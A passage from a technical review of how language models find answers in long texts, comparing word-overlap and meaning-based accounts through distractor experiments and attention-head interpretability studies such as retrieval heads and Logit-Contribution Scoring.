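| Maria fixed the bicycle. Omar sold the bike. | High | Low | 100% | 96% |
| Maria fixed the bicycle. Omar sold the bicycle. | High | High | 50% | 90% |
| Maria fixed the bike. Omar sold the bike. | Low | Low | 50% | 88% |
| Maria fixed the bike. Omar sold the bicycle. | Low | High | 0% | 70% |

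A reader that relied only on meaning would be equally accurate in all four rows, but one that relied only on word overlap would have to guess in the middle two, where the sentences overlap equally with the question.

The original questions, "Who repaired the bicycle?" and "Who fixed the bike?", cover only the first and last of these situations. Both overlaps change from one question to the other, so comparing the questions can't show whether shared words in the answer sentence help the model or shared words in the rival hurt it.

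The full grid separates the effect of the answer sentence's overlap from the effect of the rival's. In the invented data, accuracy averages 93% when the answer sentence has high overlap and 79% when it has low overlap, a difference of 14 points. Accuracy averages 92% when the rival has low overlap and 80% when it has high overlap, a difference of 12 points. The two differences add up to an overlap effect of 26 points, which is also the difference between the first and last rows. This effect would be 100 points for the pure overlap reader and zero for the pure meaning reader.

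The shared word in the rival lowers the imaginary model's accuracy by 6 points when the answer sentence also contains that word (96% to 90%), and by 18 points when it doesn't (88% to 70%). The interaction is the difference between these losses, 12 points. A large interaction doesn't necessarily mean strong reliance on overlap, since the pure overlap reader loses 50 points in both cases and so has an interaction of zero.

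Much of an interaction can also arise because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Odds avoid this problem. An accuracy of 96% means 24 right answers for each wrong one, and 90% means 9, so the rival's shared word divides the odds by about 2.7. In the other case the odds fall from about 7.3 to 2.3, a factor of 3.1, so the two losses are nearly the same when measured in odds.

Equal factors are what a simple choice rule predicts. If a model gives each sentence a score and chooses between them by softmax, then

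odds of the right answer = exp(score of the answer sentence − score of the rival)

A shared word that adds a fixed amount to a sentence's score multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed factor. The rule also predicts equal accuracy in the two middle rows, because shared words add the same amount to both scores or to neither. If a real model did much worse when both sentences had low overlap, shared words would be affecting more than the choice between the two sentences. In a long text, for instance, they might also help the model find either sentence.

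*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this structure in an experiment but varies meaning instead of wording. Each of its 19 texts includes an object that a later phrase refers to and a competing object. The four versions of each text vary whether each object is a typical member of a category, such as a chair, or an untypical one, such as a stool. The same design would test the overlap account if it varied shared words instead of typicality.

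### What must be held equal

The four texts should differ only in overlap, which requires several controls.

The answer sentence and its rival should each come first in half of the texts. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave a small language model, nanochat, one document with the answer and up to four distractors. The model was most accurate when the answer document was closest to the question and least accurate when it was between distractors. If the rival always came last, closest to the question, it would have an advantage unrelated to its words.

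A longer sentence has more words that might match the question and more tokens that can attract attention. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) limits every distractor to a fixed number of words. It then replaces the distractors most relevant to the question with ones that a search program ranked much lower, keeping the amount of text roughly the same.

To control for word rarity, the experimenter should repeat the grid with "Who repaired the bike?", as in the earlier design for paraphrases, so that "bicycle" isn't always the matching word.

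All four texts are about the same kind of vehicle. A low-overlap rival such as "Omar sold the piano" would differ from "Omar sold the bicycle" in topic as well as wording. Even so, a reader may take "the bike" and "the bicycle" in one text to be different vehicles, so people should answer the same questions to check that they still consider Maria the right answer.

Even without the text, a model might prefer "Maria" because the name is more common, or "Omar" because it associates repairs with men. The experimenter can balance out this preference by adding a second copy of each text with the names swapped, so that Omar fixes and Maria sells. A model that always answered "Maria" would then be right in one copy and wrong in the other, so it would average 50% in every row and show no overlap effect.

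Both names should also occur in every text. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models give a higher score to a word merely because it has appeared in the prompt. Even a random word, "Promotion", became more likely to follow "Greece is located in" once it had appeared in the prompt. If the experimenter compared a text that mentions Omar with one that doesn't, "Omar" might score higher for this reason alone.

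Finally, the distractor must not give the correct answer, even in different words. *The First Drop of Ink* used GPT-4o mini to discard hard distractors that contained the answer in any form.

### Sentences added to SQuAD passages

The classic experiment on misleading overlap predates today's language models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence resembling the question to the end of SQuAD passages. Their main procedure, AddSent, had four steps:

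1. Change the question's meaning by replacing some words with antonyms or similar names and numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
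4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

The resulting sentence shares four of the original question's seven words but doesn't answer it. AddSent tried up to five such sentences on each model and kept the most harmful one. Across 16 models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A single approved sentence, chosen at random without testing it on the model, still reduced the average to about 47. The same random sentences lowered human scores only from 92.6 to 89.2.

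As the overlap account predicts, the models' wrong answers came mostly from the distractor. Jia and Liang examined questions that their four main models, versions of BiDAF and another early network called Match-LSTM, had answered exactly right before the distractor was added. When a model then failed under AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people, the figure was 27.3%, so most human errors were unrelated to the distractor.

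Two further patterns suggest that shared words contributed. AddSent always changes at least one of the question's words, so its distractor shares few words with a short question and many with a long one. Of the questions that the combined version of BiDAF still got right, 32.7% had at most eight words, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. Overlap with the original passage also seemed to help the model. The question and passage shared a run of four words in 41.5% of the cases it got right and 21.0% of those it got wrong. These figures compare different questions, though, and the longer ones may have been harder for other reasons.

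A strict count of shared words doesn't explain every case. One question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The sentence about John Elway, the right answer, contains 10 of the question's 13 different words. The added sentence, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", contains only three of them, yet BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Looser matching could explain this, since 37 is close to 38 and "Champ Bowl XXXIV" resembles "Super Bowl XXXIII". The added sentence also puts "Quarterback" directly before the name, whereas Elway's sentence doesn't describe him as a quarterback.

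Jia and Liang tested the effect of shared words in gibberish by using a search program to build ten-word strings. When the program could use only common words, the average score of the four main models fell from 75.7 to 46.1. When it could also use words from the question, the score fell to 6.7.

But the strings worked best against the model the program had chosen them for. Strings that reduced one version of BiDAF to 4.8 left the two versions of Match-LSTM at 58.4 and 60.5. A string's overlap with the question is the same for every model, so overlap alone can't explain this difference. The search must have found weaknesses specific to each model.

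AddSent also lacks half of the crossed design because it never puts a fake answer in a sentence that shares few words with the question. So some of its effect may come from adding any plausible answer at the end of a passage. After Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when they moved the added sentence to the beginning and used new fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore randomized the position and used a wider range of fake answers in its training examples.

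### A repeated keyword in NoLiMa

Modarressi and colleagues tested distractors on prompted models by adding one irrelevant sentence to NoLiMa's texts. For the question "Which character has been to Dresden?", they added "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper." They placed the distractor at random in the middle 60% of the text, at least a fifth of the text's length from the answer sentence, so neither sentence could benefit from being next to the other and the distractor was never at the very end.

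A model's effective length is the longest tested text at which it keeps more than 85% of its base score. The distractor reduced GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. Its base score also fell, from 99.3% to 93.8%, which lowered the threshold to about 80%. GPT-4o must therefore have scored no more than about 80% at 2,000 tokens, compared with 98.0% at that length without the distractor. Llama 3.3 70B did even worse, and its base score fell from 97.3% to 84.4%.

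This is a large effect for one sentence, but the models weren't selecting a wrong fact, because the added sentence names no character they could give as an answer. The repeated keyword may have drawn attention away from Yuki's sentence, leaving the models to guess a name from elsewhere in the text. The wrong names they gave might have helped to test this explanation, but Modarressi and colleagues don't report them.

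A simple word count wouldn't predict the effect either. The distractor shares only "Dresden" with the six-word question, and Yuki's sentence shares only "to". The distractor overlaps more only if rare words are given more weight. The test also doesn't separate the effect of repeating a word from the effect of mentioning the same subject. A distractor that mentioned "the capital of Saxony" would bring up the same city without repeating its name. If it did as much harm, the cause would be the subject rather than the repeated word.

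A small change would make the test measure which fact a model selects. The added sentence could be "Omar read an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper" in one version, with "Toledo" replacing "Dresden" in another. Neither sentence shows that Omar has been to Dresden. If models answered "Omar" more often in the first version, the mention of Dresden would have led them to a specific wrong fact.

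### Four distractors in Context Rot

The distractors in Chroma's experiment do contain wrong answers. The question was again "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the right answer was to write every week. Chroma wrote four similar sentences with other advice:

| Sentence | Why it isn't the answer | Question words it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Answer sentence | – | 9/12 |
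| Distractor 1 | The advice came from a professor | 8/12 |
| Distractor 2 | It was the worst advice | 10/12 |
| Distractor 3 | The classmate was from high school | 10/12 |
| Distractor 4 | The speaker no longer thinks it was the best | 11/12 |

A single distractor reduced accuracy, and all four together reduced it further. The distractors' effects also differed more as the texts got longer. Chroma placed the sentences about writing among research papers and examined the wrong answers that models gave with all four distractors present. Distractors 2 and 3 appeared most often in those answers.

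A model that relied only on word overlap would have chosen distractor 4 every time, because it shares the most words with the question, but this did not happen. The weaker version of the account fits somewhat better, because distractors 2 and 3 share more words with the question than the answer sentence does. But the distractors also differ in meaning, and regardless of word overlap, a model might overlook that a classmate was from high school more easily than it overlooks "but not anymore".

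Chroma did not separate the effect of shared words from that of shared topic, because all four distractors are about writing advice and share most of the question's words. Distractors 2 to 4 are also longer than the answer sentence. A cleaner comparison would keep the professor as the source of the advice and change only the wording, with one version beginning "The best writing advice I got from my college professor" and the other reading "My lecturer at university gave me this top tip on prose". The quoted part of the first shares nine words with the question, and the second shares only "my".

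When Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were uncertain, they tended to reply that the text contained no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both replies count as errors, but only a wrong answer shows which sentence the model may have used.

### Wrong answers in newer studies

Several newer studies vary how similar a distractor is to the question, but similarity in these studies usually combines wording and topic. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured similarity with sentence embeddings and found that as it rose, accuracy fell and models wrote longer reasoning before answering. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more similar distractors lowered average accuracy on analogies from 52.3% to 21.0% and on mathematics from 87.8% to 79.7%, but raised it on a context task from 93.8% to 97.8%.

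*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of particular shared words. Each prompt contained 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in total, and a question about a fictional character, such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The models also had to cite the record they had used. In two conditions, the other 299 records used the same template as the right one but contained a different answer. These records named unrelated characters in one condition and characters with the same surname, such as Robert Baratheon, in the other.

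The right record shares four of the question's five words. A record about an unrelated character shares two ("castle" and "is"), and a record about another Baratheon shares three. The table shows correct answers out of successful calls.

| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 51 of 51 | 60 of 60 |
| Same fictional world, other kinds of fact | 36 of 36 | 60 of 60 |
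| Same template, unrelated characters | 32 of 36 | 58 of 60 |
| Same template, same surname | 32 of 32 | 59 of 60 |

Adding the surname to the distractors increased their overlap with the question but produced no additional errors. This is some evidence against the idea that each shared word makes a distractor more likely to cause an error. But the differences amount to a few answers, and more than a third of the calls to Claude failed, perhaps including the hardest cases. The characters are also well known, so the models may have learned some of the facts in training.

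The study can't refute the strict overlap account, because the right record always shares the most words with the question. A model that chose records only by word overlap would have answered every question correctly. In the crossed design, all of these prompts fall in the half where the answer sentence has high overlap.

Claude cited the right record in 32 of the 36 cases with unrelated characters, the same number it answered correctly, which suggests that it selected the wrong record in the other four. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, even for the three questions it answered wrongly, so its errors may have arisen after it had found the record.

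In a smaller test in the same study, GPT-4o had to find a fact in up to 1,000 sentences from a novel, among decoys that gave other values in the same phrasing. It answered all ten questions correctly with 100 sentences, and eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. All six wrong answers were values from the decoys. A prompted model can therefore select a wrong fact when the distractors resemble the answer sentence. The test doesn't show that shared words caused the errors, because it had no decoys with the same values in different wording.

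Distractors can also match the answer sentence so closely that the question becomes impossible to answer. In another test, a small Gemma model had to report a secret code from a text with 50 distractors. When one distractor repeated the answer sentence with only the number changed, accuracy fell to 67%, and with two it fell to 33%. The study presents this as evidence that a few confusable distractors cause most of the loss in accuracy. But if only the number differs, nothing in the text shows which code is right. Guessing would give 50% with one such distractor and 33% with two, and with 15 trials per condition, the results are close to that. Distractors with the same format but a different label, such as "backup code", left accuracy at 100%, so the model could distinguish similar sentences when one word showed which was relevant.

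*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) used far more data, with 200 items in each condition and nearly 48,000 measurements. Distractors of mixed types were 18 to 47 percentage points easier than distractors of the same type as the right item. Making the distractors nearly identical to the right item had no significant further effect, with differences of 3.83 and 5.52 points. If the near-identical distractors also shared more words with the question, this is evidence against overlap as the main source of difficulty, and suggests that distractors are hard mostly because they are the same type as the right item.

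## Attention heads that copy tokens and heads that carry meaning

The experiments described so far changed a question or a text and recorded the model's answer. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also identify the attention heads involved in an answer and disable them. Most of the evidence from this method concerns the copying step rather than the matching step.

### Token heads and concept heads

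An induction head copies one token at a time, but many words consist of several tokens. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy a whole word by its meaning, which they call concept induction heads. They scored each head by activation patching:

1. They wrote a line of random tokens ending in a word such as "waxwing", which the model reads as "w", "ax" and "wing". A second line repeated the random tokens and stopped after "w".
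2. They made another prompt with the same second line but different tokens in the first line, which left nothing to copy.
3. They took one head's output at the last random token of the original prompt and inserted it at the same place in the other prompt.
4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w".

For a set C of 1,024 names and phrases, where c₂ is the second token of each, the score is

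concept copying score = average over C of [P(c₂ with the inserted output) − P(c₂ without it)]

To find heads that carry meaning, Feucht and colleagues placed a word after random tokens and measured how strongly each head promoted the word's second token at the last random token. If the word begins with the tokens "w" and "ax", the next token at that point is "w", so a head that copies only the next token has no reason to promote "ax". To find token-copying heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked high on both. Some heads also promoted the second of two random tokens, but at most a third as strongly as the best heads promoted the second token of a real word.

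Token heads and concept heads attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane" (split into "window", "p" and "ane"), its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Only the position of "ane" can hold information about the whole word, because the model has not processed all three tokens before then.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each type by replacing each head's activity with its average over random documents. The model had to read a list of ten words and write a second list, for example by translating each word. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

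| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Write the words in capitals | Little change | Little change |
| Give translations, synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but disabling the token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B. The pattern also appeared for single-token words, though the separation was weaker.

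With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it should have copied. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out a phrase. Llama-3-8B turned a loop in a short program into an equivalent single line. These models can therefore reproduce the meaning of a passage after losing much of their ability to copy its tokens.

Disabling concept heads may do some of its damage by removing information about the task. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score was also the strongest function vector head, a type that carries task information. Without it, the model might lack the information that the task is translation. Feucht and colleagues separated the two roles by patching head outputs from one prompt into another. They took the concept heads' output from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted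 it into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads between such prompts changed the language of the answer but not the word's meaning.

None of these tasks involves answering a question about a text. A model can find the next word to translate by its position in the list, and it doesn't have to choose among sentences that might contain the answer. Even a model with concept heads could answer "Who fixed the bike?" by matching the word "bike" literally to Omar's sentence and then copying his name as a unit. A direct test would be to disable the concept heads and check whether the model then fails only on paraphrased questions.

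### The copying rule for retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that carry facts out of long texts. They ran standard needle tests and checked each head every time the model wrote a token. A head received credit if the token it attended to most was in the answer sentence and was the same as the token the model wrote. For each test,

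retrieval score = tokens of the answer sentence that the head copied / tokens in the answer sentence

They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold in models from four families, with 6 to 34 billion parameters.

When Wu and colleagues disabled the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Disabling the same number of random heads did far less damage. In Mistral-7B, disabling retrieval heads lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, so the heads matter for more realistic questions too.

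Wu and colleagues also looked at errors models made with all heads working. When a model extracted the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, so the failure was in matching rather than copying. When the model made up an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carries little information.

The rule favors literal copying because the attended token must be identical to the written one. If an earlier head has stored "Maria" at the position of "bicycle", a later head that copies the name from there gets no credit, because "bicycle" and "Maria" are different tokens.

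Long answers strengthen this bias. One of Wu and colleagues' answer sentences recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. Once the model has written "eating a", an ordinary induction head can find "sandwich" by matching those words in the context. Only the start of the answer has to come from a match with the question, but every token counts equally towards the score, so a head can score highly without helping to select the sentence.

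In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) used the same method to look for retrieval heads in Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models on NoLiMa, where questions and answer sentences share almost no words. The highest average score of any head fell from 0.97 on the standard needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to the requirement for identical tokens.

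Two other features of the rule could contribute. A NoLiMa answer is only a name, so if the score is still divided by the length of the whole sentence, a head that always copied a two-token name from a twelve-token sentence would score only 0.17. The rule also counts only the most attended token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B goes to a few tokens with little content, such as the first one. A head could put most of its attention on those tokens and still copy "Yuki" with the rest, but the rule would not count the copy.

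### Heads that change from token to token

A fixed list of retrieval heads comes from averaging over many tests. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying rule separately to each token a model wrote. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads met the rule at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once.

Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that a long fixed list includes nearly all of the active heads, although they conclude that it misses most of them. They measured the similarity between the list and the set of active heads as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. For the top 20 heads, the similarity was 0.35, which corresponds to roughly nine of the 13 active heads. For the top 100, it was 0.124, close to the maximum of 0.130 possible for a list that long. The active heads therefore change from token to token,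 but nearly all of them come from the same tenth of the model's heads.

The model did much worse when Lin and colleagues disabled the heads active at each step than when they disabled the same number from the fixed list. This is not surprising, since they had picked exactly the heads that were about to copy the right token. But it means that other literal copying heads may still supply the answer when an experimenter disables only a fixed list.

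### Attention from the question to the passage

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement for identical tokens. Their score measures how much attention a head pays to the relevant passage while the model reads the question. For a question Q and a relevant passage D,

score = (1 / |Q|) Σ_{i in Q} Σ_{j in D} A_ij

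Here A_ij is the attention weight from question token i to passage token j, and |Q| is the number of tokens in the question. This score doesn't require the model to generate any text, so it is closer to the matching step.

The new rule selected largely different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of its top 32 were also in the copying rule's top 32. Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories to find the new heads, yet disabling them made the model fail almost completely on the standard needle test. The copying rule's 32 heads were selected on the needle test itself, but disabling them did much less harm.

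Both the new scoring rule and the more realistic questions helped improve the results. Zhang and colleagues used the selected heads' attention to rank messages in the chat histories, then measured what share of the relevant messages ranked at the top. With Qwen 2.5 7B, that share was 70.7% for heads selected by the copying rule on the needle test, 79.7% for heads selected by the new rule on the same test, and 83.2% for those selected on the chat questions.

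Comparing these heads with BM25, the word-matching score, gives some indication of what they attend to. The figures are the percentages of relevant passages that each method ranked near the top, using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | BM25 | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Chat histories, first ten messages | 67.5 | 91.8 |
| Claims about books, first five chapters | 83.7 | 97.0 |

If the heads attended only to repeated words, they would probably not do so much better than a good word-matching program like BM25. The result for books is especially useful because Zhang and colleagues had selected the heads using chat histories. But BM25 already did well on both tasks, so shared words were often available as a cue. A head that attends from "bicycle" in the question to "bicycle" in the passage gets as much credit as one that attends to "bike". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand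 what makes the heads effective.

The NoLiMa benchmark removes most of the words shared between question and context. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) split NoLiMa's texts into chunks and compared each chunk with the question inside Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA language model. In each attention layer, they averaged the query vectors (produced by W_Q) of the question's tokens and the key vectors (produced by W_K) of each chunk's tokens, then ranked the chunks by the product of the two averages. This ranking found the relevant chunks more often than random selection, although they had not trained the model for the task.

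The vectors that determine attention therefore contain some information about a connection in meaning. This is one of the few results that bear directly on the matching step, but it is modest. Doing better than chance takes only a little information, and information that a researcher can extract from a model may not influence its answers.

### Scoring what a head writes

Gema and colleagues approached the problem from the output side. Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring, measures how much a head's output favors the correct answer. A language model has an output vector u_y for every token y in its vocabulary. It multiplies this vector by the final contents of the residual stream to get the token's logit, the score that determines its probability. In the notation of the earlier attention formula, the contribution that a head makes to the logit of y at position i by reading position j is

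contribution(i, j) = A_ij u_yᵀ W_O W_V x_j

A head gets a high value only if it both attends to the position and writes something that favors the answer. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One places 30% of its attention there but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while the other places only 8% there but contributes 1.3.

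The method then compares the answer sentence with the rest of the text. If S is the answer sentence, n is its length in tokens and N is the number of tokens available to the head, the score at one step is

score = Σ_{j in S} contribution(i, j) − [n / (N − n)] Σ_{j not in S} contribution(i, j)

The fraction scales the contribution of the rest of the text down to the length of the answer sentence. In another invented example, a 12-token sentence in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. Scaling 58.3 by 12 / 2,988 gives about 0.23, and subtracting that from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5. Without the scaling, this head would appear to get the answer mostly from irrelevant text. The final score is the average over all the answer tokens in the tests that the model passed.

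Gema and colleagues scored heads on NoLiMa's one-hop questions with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, then disabled the highest-scoring heads for 800 other tests. They measured performance with ROUGE-L against the correct answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 with no heads disabled.

| Rule used to select the heads | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
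| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying rule on the standard needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying rule on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

When randomly chosen heads were disabled, the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. Gema and colleagues also compared Logit-Contribution Scoring with the copying rule in five other models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. In each model, disabling the heads chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring lowered the score more. Disabling 50 of these heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

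### Controls and the Gemma-3-27B exception

Disabling 50 heads could simply break the model, so Gema and colleagues tested it on tasks that don't require a supplied text, such as naming the country a city is in, answering questions about well-known facts, and doing simple sums. Its performance stayed close to normal. The heads therefore matter more for using a supplied text than for recalling facts or doing arithmetic.

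The selection might also be circular, because disabling heads that promote "Yuki" should make "Yuki" less likely whatever else those heads do. Gema and colleagues address this by disabling the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as promoting the answer mainly from outside the answer sentence. This barely changed performance. The control is weaker than it looks, though, because a head that reads the answer sentence and suppresses the answer also gets a negative score, and disabling such a head wouldn't be expected to reduce performance.

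Better evidence against circularity comes from a version of the score that uses only the attention weights and ignores what the heads write. This version contains no information about the answer's logit, but disabling 50 heads selected with it still reduced Qwen3-8B's performance to 0.148. The benefit of including what the heads write varied by model. In Qwen3-32B, disabling heads selected with the full score reduced performance to 0.077, compared with 0.346 for attention alone. The two versions did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

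In Gemma-3-27B, selecting heads by attention alone worked better than using the full score. Disabling 20 heads selected by attention lowered performance to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for 20 heads selected by the full score. One possible reason is that the formula measures a head's direct effect on the output and misses effects that later layers transform. Correcting for some of these effects closed much of the gap when Gema and colleagues disabled many heads, but it made the method worse at selecting the top few. The exception remains largely unexplained.

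Logit-Contribution Scoring identifies an effective group of heads more reliably than important individual heads. Gema and colleagues also patched each head separately in two models and measured its effect on the answer. Of the ten heads with the largest effect in each model, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the method's top ten.

### Copying the name and finding the sentence

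Gema and colleagues call these heads non-literal because NoLiMa's questions share almost no words with the answer sentences. But the name the model has to produce does occur in the answer sentence. Because the score is a sum over the whole sentence, it can be high both for a head that attends to "Yuki" and copies it literally and for one that attends to "Semper Opera House" and writes "Yuki".

The score also doesn't show how the head located the sentence. The head could have matched something about Dresden in the question to the opera house in the sentence, or an earlier head could have done the matching and passed on the sentence's location. If the question named the opera house, the same head might copy "Yuki" after a literal match. Logit-Contribution Scoring therefore identifies part of the copying step, but not what the matching step compares.

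Gema and colleagues disabled the heads by replacing each head's query with its average over 50 tests, leaving the matrices that determine what the head writes unchanged. The head could then no longer direct its attention according to the question. The collapse shows that these heads need a query that depends on the prompt, but it does not show whether that query contains a keyword, a meaning or a pointer.

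The highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B are in layers 29 to 34 of 36, so matching could take place in many earlier layers. The heads' late position doesn't prove that it does, because the formula tends to give higher scores to heads close to the output. Matching could also happen at an earlier token, for instance while the model reads "Dresden" in the question.

Disabling the same heads also harmed performance on the standard needle test in five of the six models, so the models seem to use many of the same heads for literal and non-literal questions. Performance always fell more on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the heads contribute only when the question and answer sentence use different words. It could also mean that NoLiMa is harder. If the model finds the sentence only through a weak match, losing a few copying heads may make it fail, while with a strong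 literal match it can lose more heads and still find the sentence.

The earlier design, which uses either "bicycle" or "bike" in the question and either word in the text, would help separate the two explanations because it changes only whether the words match. Heads that matter only when the words differ would probably contribute to matching. Heads that matter equally in all four cases would more likely do the copying.

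### Reader heads and the length of a match

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* used passages from four novels to examine literal matching in Mistral-7B. It selected 16 "reader heads", which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, based on how well the token after that occurrence predicted the model's own next token. Thirteen of the 16 were the same whichever half of the novels the study used to choose them.

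These heads often choose a different occurrence from a rule that looks for the longest run of matching tokens. The study also measured how much their choice helps predict the model's output. Each method below copies the token that followed one earlier occurrence of the current token, and the methods differ only in which occurrence they choose. The figures show how many percentage points of agreement with the model's prediction each method adds to a simple word-based forecast, on the two halves of the novels.

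| How the occurrence is chosen | Added agreement |
|---|---|
| By the 16 reader heads | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| By the best rule that uses only the text | Up to 0.96 |
| Latest occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |

Rules that use only the text recover a little over half of the heads' advantage, so the heads do more than match the last few tokens. They still respond to literal matches. Averaged over all heads in the model, a token that follows a one-token match gets 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance, compared with 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a longer one. All 13 consistently selected reader heads also attend more strongly after longer matches.

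The study acknowledges three limits to this result. Every occurrence it considered repeats the current token, so the heads always had at least one literal match to attend to. It did not measure how often other candidates in the same text share no preceding tokens, which would show how unusual the occurrences the heads attend to are. It also did not disable the heads, so their role in producing the answer is only inferred from their behavior.

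### Finding a passage by its word or by a description

The same study also includes a test with questions, and its results favor the overlap account much more. A long text contained a seven-digit code next to a word that identified it, along with three decoys in the same format. The question either repeated the identifying word or described the thing without sharing any content word with the passage, for example by referring to "the pet" when the passage says "the cat".

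| Model | Description, 1,000 tokens back | Description, far back | Same word, far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (far: 32,000 tokens) | 95.1% | 6 of 81 | 72 of 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (far: 128,000) | 88.9% | 7 of 81 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (far: 128,000) | 98.8% | 0 of 82 | 77 of 82 |

All three models could connect the description to the passage when the passage was close to the question. When it was far back, they did worse than random guessing among the four codes, but they still found it when the question repeated its word. This is strong evidence that a literal match helped them find distant passages. Not all language models fail without a literal match, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash found NoLiMa's vegan and lactose-intolerant characters in far longer texts.

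The models did much better when they first wrote down a name for the described thing. Mistral-7B's correct answers rose from 9 to 56 of 81, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 13 to 61. As with NoLiMa's questions that name the landmark, the improvement could come from the shared word or from the inference already being done.

The study also tested when the matching takes place, by hiding the passage from the model during part of the question. With three decoys, Mistral-7B gave the right code in 75 of 81 cases when the passage became visible just before the identifying word in the question, and in none when it became visible just after. In a smaller test, the model also got none right when the passage was hidden again before it wrote the digits. The model therefore needed access to the passage both while reading the identifying word and while writing the code.

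This fits a model that matches the identifying word as it reads the question and copies the code later. The timing was less strict in some versions without decoys. In one, Mistral-7B still answered 14 of 16 questions when the passage appeared only after the identifying word, but in another it answered none of 28. All these questions repeated the passage's word, so the results show when the model makes the match, but not whether it compares the word itself or its meaning. Hiding the passage in the same way when the question uses a nearby description, which Mistral-7B can usually resolve, would help show whether matching by meaning happens at the same point.

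## Interventions on how models look up paired entities

In the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the two clauses differ only in their names and foods. Only the second clause shares the word "pie" with the question "Who loves pie?", and it also contains the answer, so the overlap account and the meaning account both predict "Ann". Such lists are still useful for interventions because an experimenter can change the names, the foods and the order separately to see which the model uses to find the answer.

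### Tags that mark a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by a similar sentence about Bob and Thailand. The question asked which city one of them lives in. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds the same tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. For name e and country a in pair k, the vectors would be

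name vector = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

country vector = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the name or country, and the b terms represent which pair it belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose b term matches his.

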